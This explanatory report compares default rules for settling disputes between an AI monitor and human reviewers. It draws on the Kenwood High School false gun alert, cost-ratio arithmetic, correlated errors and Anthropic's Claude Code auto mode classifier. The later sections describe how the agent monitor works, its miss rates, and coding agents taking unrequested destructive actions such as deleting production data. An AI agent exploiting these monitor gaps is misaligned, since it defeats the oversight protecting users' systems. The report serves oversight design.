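# Which signal wins by default when an AI monitor and other evidence disagree

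## What happens when a monitor and other evidence disagree

An AI monitor is an automated system that examines an action, a message, a payment or an image and either flags it as harmful or clears it. Banks run monitors on card payments, social media companies run them on posts, and software companies run them on the commands that AI agents try to execute. The monitor is rarely the only source of evidence. A person may have looked at the same action, an earlier instruction may cover it, and whoever took the action usually has a reason why it is fine. The default rule determines what happens to the action when these disagree and nobody steps in to decide. There are five main candidates for this rule, each with serious arguments behind it.

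### The false alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, sixteen-year-old Taki Allen was eating crisps and waiting with friends for a lift home after football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The district had installed Omnilert, a commercial system that searches images from the school's security cameras for guns, in 2023. At 7:04 p.m., Omnilert flagged Allen as possibly holding a gun.

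Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives a timeline of what followed. Between 7:05 and 7:06, the district's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager, and a Safe Schools Facilitator from the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal, Kate Smith, who did not know it had been cancelled, reported it to the school resource officer, the police officer who works with the school. That officer rang the local precinct because it was after hours. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. By his account in The Baltimore Banner, they found only the crisp packet. Tsui and Sottile report in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* that he told a local television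 station he had wondered whether he was about to die.

Omnilert's maker told Tsui and Sottile that "the process functioned as intended". The district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, made the same argument in remarks quoted by The Independent, saying the program was meant to raise an alert so that people could take a look. This is a better defence of the software than it sounds, because people did look. The district's safety staff had the right answer within two minutes, but armed officers still came seventeen minutes later.

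### Signals, authority and delivery

The evening involved three different matters: what each signal indicated, who had the authority to settle the disagreement, and whether the decision reached the people who acted. Concluding that "the AI got it wrong" or "the humans got it wrong" is therefore not much use for choosing a default rule.

Omnilert's software put the probability of a gun at 90%, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents Allen and three other students (*Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched*, 2026). A company spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that Omnilert's staff then verified the image and forwarded it to the district because it "closely resembled a gun being held". The district's reviewers saw no gun. Allen, when police showed him the image, saw a bag of crisps. The human verdicts conflicted,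 though all of them rested on the same few seconds of footage. In the published timeline, nobody looked at Allen himself until the police did.

According to Baltimore County Public Schools, trained staff in its Department of School Safety decide whether to validate or cancel an alert. If they validate it, the department calls the police, and if they cancel it, nobody takes further action. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts, but only "for awareness purposes". The protocol was less clear in practice. The district's spokesperson at first told The Baltimore Banner that Smith had followed protocol by alerting the school resource officer, and only on Thursday morning clarified that administrators are supposed to work directly with the central security office. The district's press office made this mistake with days to check, which makes it more understandable that a principal looking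 at a picture of an apparent gun on a phone would make it too.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after receiving several complaints and reported its findings in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner's account of the report, the district said it had trained administrators in person before switching Omnilert on, but it produced no attendance logs, and the investigators could not verify the claim. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alert system and had given no individual training. Fifteen people received the Kenwood notification, five from the school system and ten from the police department. Most of them had no role in validating or cancelling it, though any of them could have made a phone call about it.

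The Inspector General also examined how the cancellation was missed. Smith had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. The report noted that someone zooming in on a student's hand on a phone screen could easily overlook the text message announcing a cancellation. Smith told investigators that they noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and speaking to the police, who by then had cleared the grounds. Eleven minutes passed between the cancellation and the call, so lack of time does not explain the oversight.

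The different routes taken by the alert and its cancellation seem to have mattered more. The cancellation stayed within Omnilert's notifications, but the alert went on from the principal to the resource officer, the precinct and then a patrol car, and along the way it became a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. An officer who hears that report has no way of knowing that a camera system produced the suspicion, or that three reviewers have already rejected it. The reviewers' correct decision therefore didn't help Allen. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports a related finding by the Inspector General that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved.

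The dispute over racial bias also concerns both the software and the people who acted on its alert. Allen is Black, and his family suspected that the software had singled him out. The Inspector General found no bias in the flag and attributed it to the position and angle of Allen's hand, whereas the company had blamed the lighting and the colouring of the bag. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, does not accept the finding. He also asked, in The Baltimore Banner, whether the principal would have alerted the authorities about white students. That question is about the principal's judgement, so testing the software cannot settle it.

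A year later, on 17 November 2026, Allen and three friends who had been with him, Yui-Osa Ogbeide, Devon Thompson Jr. and Keith Winfield III, sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education and individual school and police officials (CBS News, *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag*). They allege that police handcuffed and searched all four of them, and that school officials used the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith (2026), *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). The district says that it had established protocols, which staff needed to follow better. Both accounts could be partly right. There was clearly a procedure for the safety office, but it is much less clear that anyone had told a principal what to do on seeing something in the picture that the safety office might have missed.

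The proposed remedies address different failures. The district addressed authority by retraining its administrators and telling them to take any concerns to the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools. The Inspector General recommended a review of how many people receive alerts, training twice a year, and use of the Omnilert app in place of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The students' lawyers want further changes to how alert information is delivered. On their case page, Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, they call for the police dispatch system to log cancellations automatically, dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone, and responding officers to know when a call began with an AI alert. They would also require designated reviewers to agree before anybody reverses a cancellation.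 A dispatcher's check looks like a better remedy than retraining because it would have caught the error whatever Smith remembered, while retraining would have helped only if Smith had remembered it under stress.

Charles County, also in Maryland, bought Omnilert in the same year as Baltimore County but sends alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," its director of school safety, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner. Stoddard said that the district had had no false positives, but he also described routinely tracing flagged students and phoning their parents if they had been playing with toy weapons, so he probably meant that no mistaken alert had got past his team. Baltimore County's spokesperson pointed out that her district is much larger.

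### Terms

At Kenwood, Omnilert was the monitor. The *acting system* is the AI, customer or user whose action the monitor checks. The term is awkward for a person, but here it refers to the teenager with the snack, because Omnilert checked what he was doing and flagged it.

A *written rule* is an instruction fixed in advance that settles a class of cases regardless of what the monitor reports or a person thinks at the time. One example would be a rule that no patrol car is sent in response to an Omnilert alert until the Department of School Safety calls. The district's protocol was not quite a written rule, because named people could decide either way. This report uses "written rule" and "acting system" instead of "policy" because administrators use "policy" to mean a written rule, while in machine learning it means an acting AI model, so a sentence about a monitor overruling a policy could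 describe two different events.

A *false alarm* is a harmless action that a monitor flags or that somebody blocks, and a *miss* is a harmful action that gets through. Kenwood was a false alarm. WTVF's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* reports a lawsuit over an alleged miss by the same vendor. The complaint says Omnilert failed to detect a student's handgun before he opened fire in a Nashville school cafeteria in January 2025, killing a sixteen-year-old girl and then himself. Antioch is a reason not to conclude from Kenwood that principals should never call the police. If the safety office had been wrong about Kenwood that Monday, Smith's call would have been the only correct response.

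The *base rate* is the share of all checked actions that are harmful, which is different from the share of alerts that turn out to matter. According to The Baltimore Banner, the Inspector General reported that Omnilert had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police. The base rate must be far lower than that, because the cameras (7,000 by the district's count, 9,500 by the Inspector General's) record an enormous number of harmless scenes for each one the software flags. When harm is this rare, even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms.

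An *override* is a human decision that goes against the monitor's signal. The cancellation at 7:06 was an override, and a routine one by the Inspector General's figures. It is also an override when a person stops an action that the monitor has cleared.

*Escalation* means passing a disputed case to another reviewer, who breaks the tie. That reviewer needs to know that there is a dispute and what each side has seen. Smith's call resembled an escalation, but the resource officer heard only that there was an alert, and passed it to people whose job was to respond.

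That leaves the *interim action*, which is whether a disputed action is held or goes ahead while it waits for a decision. The interim action can be mild. When another Omnilert alert came from Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County, in November 2025, a police supervisor asked for a precautionary search of the property. Staff moved the students to a safe area, and normal activities resumed after the all-clear, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. At Kenwood, the interim action itself caused the harm. From the officers' point of view, handcuffing Allen kept the situation under control until they knew whether he had a gun. They soon found out that he did not, but he had already had guns pointed at him. The Baltimore Banner reported that he was in therapy the following month.

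### Five defaults

The main defaults are these:

1. The monitor's objection stands. A flagged action stops, and neither a person's approval nor the acting system's explanation releases it. At Kenwood this would have meant sending police on the strength of the 7:04 alert.
2. A person has the last word. The monitor gives advice, and a named person may override it in either direction, as the Baltimore County protocol provides.
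3. A rule written in advance decides. Somebody has already settled how cases of this kind come out, and neither the monitor nor the person on duty can change the result.
4. The action waits for a third opinion. It stays on hold while a further reviewer, human or automated, looks at the evidence and breaks the tie.
5. The action goes ahead. The flag stays on record, and reviewers can look at it later and reverse what they can.

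Real arrangements mix these. Baltimore County's protocol gave people the final decision, but it also set out what to do in the meantime, which was to hold off calling the police until the safety office had validated the alert. Many organisations would sensibly choose different defaults for small and large payments. They always have to choose before knowing which signal is right, so the case for a default depends on how it would turn out across many disagreements, and one bad outcome in Baltimore County cannot settle it.

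If an organisation hasn't decided what happens when the signals conflict, the outcome depends on who acts first. Kenwood came close to this even though it had a protocol. The protocol covered alerts that the safety office validated and alerts that it cancelled, but it apparently did little to prepare a principal who had seen the first message and missed the second. One phone call brought the police even though three people had cancelled the alert. An unstated default like this favours whoever can act alone, even if others are better informed. In software, the program itself often acts first. A coding agent, an AI that writes and runs computer commands, may have a monitor checking its commands in place of a person. If the developers never decided what a flag should do, the command may run before anyone reads the warning or wait until someone notices, depending on how they happened to write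 the code.

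## How each default trades missed harms against false alarms

Suppose a coding agent tries to run 10,000 commands, 100 of which would do harm, such as by deleting files somebody needs. A monitor and a person each check every command. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful commands and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The person catches 70% and wrongly flags 2%. These hypothetical numbers are enough to work out how many harmful commands each default would miss and how many false alarms it would raise.

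We assume for now that the monitor's and the person's errors are independent, meaning the person is no more likely to miss a harmful command when the monitor has missed it, or to flag a harmless one when the monitor has flagged it.

### Ten thousand commands

The monitor catches 90 harmful commands and the person misses 30% of those, so there are 27 harmful commands that only the monitor flags. The same multiplication fills in the rest of the grid:

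| | Harmful commands | Harmless commands |
|---|---|---|
| Both object | 63 | 10 |
| Only the monitor objects | 27 | 485 |
| Only the person objects | 7 | 188 |
| Neither objects | 3 | 9,217 |

The default rule matters only for the 707 commands on which the two checkers disagree. The results are below, along with the number of commands people have to read.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Human reviews |
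|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor decides | 10 | 495 | 0 |
| Person decides | 30 | 198 | 10,000 |
| Either-objects | 3 | 683 | 9,415 |
| Both-must-object | 37 | 10 | 585 |
| Third reviewer breaks ties | 13 | 23 | 10,707 |

The default "the monitor's objection stands" could match two of these rows. It is the monitor-decides rule if nobody can stop a command that the monitor has cleared, and the either-objects rule if a person still can. Letting disputed commands go ahead gives the same numbers as the both-must-object rule, but 34 of the 37 misses are recorded as disputed, and somebody may be able to undo them. A written rule doesn't have its own row because it could prescribe any of these outcomes for a given class of commands.

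The third reviewer in the last row is as good as the person, and looks only at commands on which the first two checkers disagree. These include 34 harmful commands, of which the reviewer catches about 24, and 673 harmless ones, of which the reviewer blocks about 13. Adding the 3 harmful commands that neither checker flagged and the 10 harmless ones that both flagged gives 13 misses and 23 false alarms. These totals are probably too low, because the disputed commands are likely to be harder than average and the calculation assumes that the third reviewer does just as well on them.

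Much of the appeal of the both-must-object rule is that the person only has to read the 585 commands the monitor flagged (last column), since no other command can be blocked. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same approach in medicine, where doctors may give a second test only to patients who test positive on the first. But a sick patient whom the first test misses never gets the second test, however good it is.

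### The cost rule

None of the first four rules is best on both misses and false alarms, so the choice between them depends on the cost ratio. Let *p* be the probability that a disputed action is harmful. Count a false alarm as costing 1 and a miss as costing *r*, the cost ratio. Letting the action through then costs *p* × *r* on average, and blocking it costs 1 − *p*. Blocking is cheaper when

*r* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

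The right-hand side is the odds that the action is harmless, so the rule is to block a disputed action when the cost ratio exceeds those odds.

This is a special case of choosing the answer with the lowest expected loss, a principle that Elkan (2001) sets out for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Doctors use it too. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. At 20% the odds are four to one against cancer, so he must consider a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

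Under this rule, the best default for disputes depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Of the 512 commands that only the monitor flags, 27 are harmful, so the odds that such a command is harmless are 485 to 27, or about 18 to 1. Of the 195 that only the person flags, 7 are harmful, so the odds are about 27 to 1. If a miss is less than 18 times as bad as a false alarm, a command should be blocked only when both checkers object. If it is between 18 and 27 times as bad, the monitor's objection alone should block a command but the person's should not, so the monitor decides. Above 27 times, either objection should block the command.

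How much the choice of default matters depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the total harm, measured in false alarms, is 695 under the monitor-decides rule, 743 under either-objects, 750 under both-must-object and 798 under person-decides, so picking the wrong rule would make little difference. At a ratio of 100, the total is 983 under either-objects and 3,710 under both-must-object. It is therefore much more important to know whether a miss is 10 or 100 times as bad as a false alarm than whether it is 18 or 27 times as bad.

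The ratio of the harm from a missed attack to the harm from a false alarm should count only the harm that blocking would prevent. If a blocked agent finds another way to delete the files, the monitor has prevented less harm than it seems, and the ratio is lower. The ratio is also lower if false alarms do serious harm. At Kenwood High School, police responding to a false alarm pointed guns at a teenager, which is far less harmful than a school shooting but worse than an interrupted afternoon.

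Both thresholds depend on the base rate of harmful commands. If only 10 of the 10,000 commands were harmful, the thresholds would rise to about 181 and 271, because almost every lone objection would be a false alarm. A company that copies another's default without checking how often its own agents do harm could have its threshold wrong by a factor of ten, even if the two companies have identical software and equally good staff.

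#### Why the person never wins

"The person decides" is not the best rule at any cost ratio in this example. It requires ignoring the monitor's lone objections, which makes sense only at ratios below 18, and acting on the person's lone objections, which makes sense only at ratios above 27.

When the two disagree, the monitor's flag is more likely to be right than the person's, even though the person makes fewer errors in total (228, compared with 505). Across all commands, the person's flags are also right more often, 26% of the time compared with 15% for the monitor. But in a dispute the other checker has cleared the command, which is evidence that it is harmless. That evidence is strong when it comes from the monitor, which misses very few harmful commands, so the person's flag is then right only 3.6% of the time. It is weaker when it comes from the person, who misses 30% of harmful commands,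 so the monitor's flag is right 5.3% of the time after the person has cleared the command.

The result would reverse if the person wrongly flagged 1% of harmless commands instead of 2%. The person-only group would then contain only 94 harmless commands, still with 7 harmful ones. The threshold for acting on the person's lone objection would fall to about 13, while the monitor's would stay at about 18. Person-decides would then be the best of the four fixed rules for any cost ratio between 13 and 18. At a ratio of 15, its total cost would be 549, compared with 560 for both-must-object and 645 for monitor-decides.

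If the checkers' errors are independent, the one with the higher diagnostic odds ratio should win disputes in the middle range, and the base rate doesn't affect which one that is. This ratio, a term from medical statistics, is the odds that a checker flags a harmful action divided by the odds that it flags a harmless one. It is 171 for the monitor, 114 for the original person and 231 for the more careful one. The checker with the higher overall accuracy can be the wrong choice, as it is here.

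### Hierarchies and polyarchies

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. People who judge projects sometimes reject good ones and accept bad ones, and Sah and Stiglitz compared how these errors combine in two kinds of organisation. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, several units look for projects independently, and any one of them can approve a project.

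If running a command counts as approving a project, a hierarchy is an either-objects rule, since one refusal stops the command, and a polyarchy is a both-must-object rule. The example's monitor and person let through 3 harmful commands as a hierarchy and 37 as a polyarchy, although their individual accuracy is the same in both cases. However, the hierarchy blocks 683 harmless commands, while the polyarchy blocks 10.

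*Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) added committees to the comparison and weighed the benefit of further evaluation against its cost. A third reviewer should be judged the same way. If the person already checks every command and the cost ratio is 20, using a third reviewer lowers the cost of errors to about 287, from 695 under the best of the other rules. This takes 707 extra reviews, so it is worthwhile if each review costs less than about 0.58 of a false alarm. Above a cost ratio of about 65, either-objects does better even if the extra reviews are free, because the third reviewer would release about 10 harmful commands that either-objects would have stopped.

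Software engineers have arrived at similar advice. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, includes a design in which the strictest verdict wins. It recommends the design only if wrongly choosing the stricter outcome does much less harm than wrongly choosing the looser one, the sources examine different things, and a hold leads to a person or a later step. It warns against the design where the strict outcome is harmful, such as withholding an emergency call. The first condition is the same ratio of harms discussed earlier. The second concerns the assumption that the sources are independent, on which much of the argument so far depends.

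### When both checkers make the same mistakes

Suppose the person misses everything the monitor misses, plus another 20 harmful commands. The person and the monitor each have the same error rate as before, but the either-objects rule now misses 10 harmful commands instead of 3. The 188 commands that only the person objects to are all harmless. The rule would then be worse than letting the monitor decide, no matter how heavily misses are weighted against false alarms, because it has the same 10 misses and 188 more false alarms.

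The both-must-object rule improves slightly, from 37 misses to 30. Shared false alarms have the opposite effects. If the monitor also flagged all 198 harmless commands that the person flags, both-must-object would produce 198 false alarms instead of 10, and either-objects would produce 495 instead of 683. As Fanshawe and colleagues explain for pairs of medical tests, each kind of overlap helps one rule and hurts the other.

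*Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* repeats two worst-case bounds from the statistician Margaret Pepe that hold even when the checkers are not independent. The false alarm rate of an either-objects rule is at most the sum of the two checkers' rates, which is 7% here, or 693 commands. A both-must-object rule catches at least the sum of the two catch rates minus 100%, which is 60% here, so it misses at most 40 harmful commands.

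Real pairs are likely to fall between independence and complete overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two AI models both accept the same false claim, which corresponds to two checkers clearing the same harmful command:

joint miss rate = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the individual miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses. The first term is the rate at which both would miss if their misses were independent, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. In a study of 15 openly available models, the correlation for the models' text answers was about 0.25. At the monitor's and the person's miss rates, that correlation would give either-objects about 6.4 misses instead of 3.

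Shared misses widen the range of cost ratios in which the monitor should decide. If the false alarms stay independent, only 3.6 of the commands that the person alone flags are harmful, so the cost ratio at which they are worth blocking rises from 27 to about 53. The monitor's threshold rises only from 18 to about 21.

Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing a second checker as different as possible from the first can help less than expected. They compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, using detectors that read the models' internal activations. With one type of detector, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the rate of shared errors rose slightly. A higher miss rate can offset the benefit of a lower correlation. In the example, if the person were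 replaced by someone whose misses correlate with the monitor's at 0.26 instead of 0.36, but who misses 40% of harmful commands instead of 30%, about 8 harmful commands would still get past both.

A person and a model may share fewer errors than two models do. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a comparison on 2,133 medical cases in which doctors' errors differed more from language models' errors than different models' errors did from one another. They also cite Knight and Leveson (1986), who ran 27 separately written versions of a program through a million tests each and found that the versions failed together substantially more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, and even a checker with a completely different design can fail on them.

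Checkers can also lose their independence by seeing each other's answers. In a trial that Amoei and colleagues describe, a model that answered after a clinician reproduced all of the clinician's listed diagnoses in 48% of a sample of 58 cases. When the model answered first, the figure was 3%. This is a problem for the version of the both-must-object rule in which a person reads only flagged commands, because that person always knows what the monitor concluded.

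Measuring the overlap takes more data than most organisations will have. Amoei and colleagues propose that a hospital score its clinicians and a model separately on the same cases before using the model. In their hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, both are wrong on 1.5% of cases, compared with the 0.71% expected if their errors were independent. They suggest refusing a model if the overlap is more than 1.2 times the rate expected under independence. But at these error rates, clinicians and a model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits of 20,000. The coding example has 100 harmful commands, which is too few to reliably distinguish 3 joint misses from 6.

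Overlap also matters for the third reviewer. If that reviewer always agrees with the first person, the result is the same as letting the first person decide, with 30 misses and 198 false alarms. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, analyse this design, in which a second person settles disputes between a first person and a machine. When people's decisions closely resembled both each other's and the machine's, no combination of accuracies let the design beat both the machine alone and a majority vote of three people. Asking the monitor again cannot replace a third reviewer. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models and found that repeated answers from the same model had almost perfectly correlated underlying errors. Taking the majority of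 three such answers brought almost no improvement.

Even so, an organisation that cannot measure overlap can get most of the benefit from the cost rule. Li and Hai tested ways of choosing how many models must approve an item before it passes. Simple majority voting had a loss of 60.25 (lower is better). Choosing the number by the costs of the two errors reduced the loss to 52.50, even though it wrongly assumed the models' errors were independent. Accounting for the correlations reduced it only slightly more, to 50.77. These were committees of three to nine models on four benchmark tasks, so the proportions may not carry over to one monitor and one person. It is still risky to rely on the cost rule when a missed harm is much worse than a false alarm and both signals tend to miss the same harms. Blocking an item whenever either one objects then looks safe but may add little safety. *Robust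 Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a compatible result, that a decision-maker can safely use less of an AI's signal to overrule a person when their errors are positively correlated.

### When a pair beats both of its members

An organisation that pays for both a monitor and a person presumably hopes that their final decision will be right more often than either would be alone. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) call this synergy and work out exactly when it happens.

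They begin with four fixed ways to combine two verdicts, which are the first four rules in the example under different names. Full Automation follows the machine, and Algorithmic Aversion follows the person. Diagnostic Alertness treats a patient as ill if either verdict is positive, and Diagnostic Skepticism requires both to be. All four satisfy a condition called Agreement, which means that when the person and the machine give the same answer, that answer is final. In the coding example, Agreement is sensible for any realistic weighting of misses against false alarms. Blocking the commands that neither checker flagged would make sense only if a miss were about 3,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and in that case it would probably be better to switch the agent off.

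The other two conditions concern disputes. Human Correction holds if the machine is wrong in more than half of the disputes that end in the person's favour. Algorithmic Correction holds if the person is wrong in more than half of the disputes that end in the machine's favour. The main theorem is that a pair satisfying Agreement achieves synergy exactly when both conditions hold.

Under Agreement, the final decision differs from the machine's only when the person and the machine disagree and the final decision follows the person. In each of these disputes, the pair gains one correct decision over the machine if the person is right and loses one if the person is wrong, so the pair beats the machine exactly when the person is right in most of them. The same argument with the roles swapped shows when the pair beats the person. Campagner and colleagues also prove a version without Agreement, which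 adds the cases where the final decision contradicts both the person and the machine. The pair can still beat both if any net loss from those cases is smaller than its gain over each of them in the disputes.

Both conditions are needed, and settling most disputes correctly is not enough. If the person decides in the coding example, 492 of the 707 disputes (about 70%) end correctly, yet the pair is only as accurate as the person alone because no dispute ends in the monitor's favour. The both-must-object rule does achieve synergy, with 47 errors against 228 for the person and 505 for the monitor. When only the monitor flags something, the rule follows the person, who is right 485 times and wrong 27 times. When only the person flags something, it follows the monitor, which is right 188 times and wrong 7 times.

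The theorem's weakness is that it weights misses and false alarms equally, and accuracy measured that way is a poor guide when harm is rare and serious. Switching off both checkers and running every command would produce only 100 errors, fewer than the monitor or the person alone would make.

The proof still works, though, if each miss counts as much as *r* false alarms. The both-must-object rule beats both the monitor and the person when *r* is below 18, and the either-objects rule does when *r* is above 27. Between 18 and 27, none of the four fixed rules can beat the monitor alone. A person could still improve on it, but only by choosing which flags to override more accurately than the person in the example does. When *r* is 20, overrides do more good than harm only if the person releases more than 20 harmless commands for every harmful one, and the person in the example releases 18.

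## The case for letting the monitor's objection stand

The person in the coding example caught 70% of harmful commands. People who approve commands for real coding agents seem to catch far fewer, which is the main reason several companies now let a monitor decide instead. These companies argue that people stop reading when an agent keeps asking for permission, while a monitor checks the five-hundredth command as carefully as the first. A monitor can also check far more commands than people can. A company can run it repeatedly on the same commands to measure how often it is wrong, then adjust it.

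The main example is Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. By default, it used to ask users before running most commands or editing files. In March 2026 Anthropic added auto mode, in which a second AI model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a safer option for people who would otherwise switch off all the checks. By August the company went further. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. Since 14 August, new sessions on most plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise.

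### How auto mode works

The monitor is the second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code first applies any rules the user or their employer has set. It then allows read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder, which developers can usually reverse. The rest, mainly shell commands and anything that uses the network, go to the classifier before they run.

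Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes a two-stage classifier. The first stage is a fast yes-or-no filter instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. Claude Code blocks the action only if both stages of the monitor object.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision. The agent's opinion of its own action therefore has no effect on the classifier's decision.

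When Claude Code blocks an action in auto mode, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. Users cannot change these thresholds. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. Claude Code also blocks the action if the classifier fails to return a verdict.

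A user can still release most blocked actions, but only by naming the action and whatever makes it dangerous. Telling the agent "you can force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history) releases nothing unless the user also names the branch. An approval normally covers one action. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* also describes a few blocks that no user instruction can release. Users can add blocks too. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow.

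In auto mode, the classifier's objection stands even if the agent disagrees or the user has given vague approval, but specific approval usually overrides it. Users lose the routine chance to object to actions the classifier has cleared, so auto mode is closer to the monitor-decides rule than to the either-objects rule.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, compared with 93% in its March post. It takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex, and notes that the same users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans.

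The approval rate is weak evidence on its own. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that a similar monitor in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, approves 99.1% of the actions that reach it, and they treat this as a sign that the monitor is usable. The comparison with plans is not much stronger evidence, because people often reject a plan just because they want the work done differently.

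By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had avoided permission prompts by either using the mode that skips all checks or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", and such commands can do almost anything. A default that asks people about everything may therefore not keep them in charge for long, and for many users the realistic alternative to a monitor is no check at all.

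*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) makes the same argument for Cursor, a coding tool that now gives new users a monitor by default. All three companies sell coding agents, and an agent that interrupts less is a better product. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer interviews that Anthropic published, reports that Claude Code works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. The companies may well be right about fatigue, but they would have had a commercial reason to make this change even if they were wrong.

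*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to show how fatigue could make extra human review harmful. The simulated reviewer is perfect for a fixed number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to 20%. With a reviewer who tired after 25 reviews, sending all 125 test actions for review let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only 64% of the actions, chosen by a monitor's risk scores, let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Reviewing more harmless actions had tired the reviewer and made them miss more dangerous ones. As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, so it does not show how quickly real reviewers tire.

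### The tester study

Anthropic's main evidence about real reviewers comes from a study of 1,053 professional testers it hired through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment set up for the study, knowing they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

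The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. The other two groups follow by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

We can then work out how many dangerous commands each default would have caught:

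| Rule | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Either-objects | 943 | 110 |
| Monitor decides | 937 | 116 |
| Person decides | 143 | 910 |
| Both-must-object | 137 | 916 |

Letting the testers veto commands too would have caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. The testers were already a weak check, and the commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder than average for people.

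The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits the fatigue argument, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. But fatigue cannot be the main reason they did so badly, because even early in a session they approved about five in six dangerous commands.

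The testers may not have understood the commands, or they may not have cared, since they were paid to work on somebody else's project in an artificial environment and had little to lose. A developer whose own database was at risk would presumably read more carefully. The study cannot show how much more carefully, but that developer would need a catch rate more than six times the testers' to match the classifier.

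Some developers may be that good. Anthropic concedes in its engineering post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The August announcement still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems a live service runs on). The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he also points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the classifier let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

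Anthropic designed the study and sells the product that performed best in it. The gap is so large that modest bias in the design probably wouldn't reverse the result, but the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the difference.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real use, where users, unlike testers, have something at stake. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database, for example, counted as severe harm. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severely harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The rate was higher in manual sessions at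 every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

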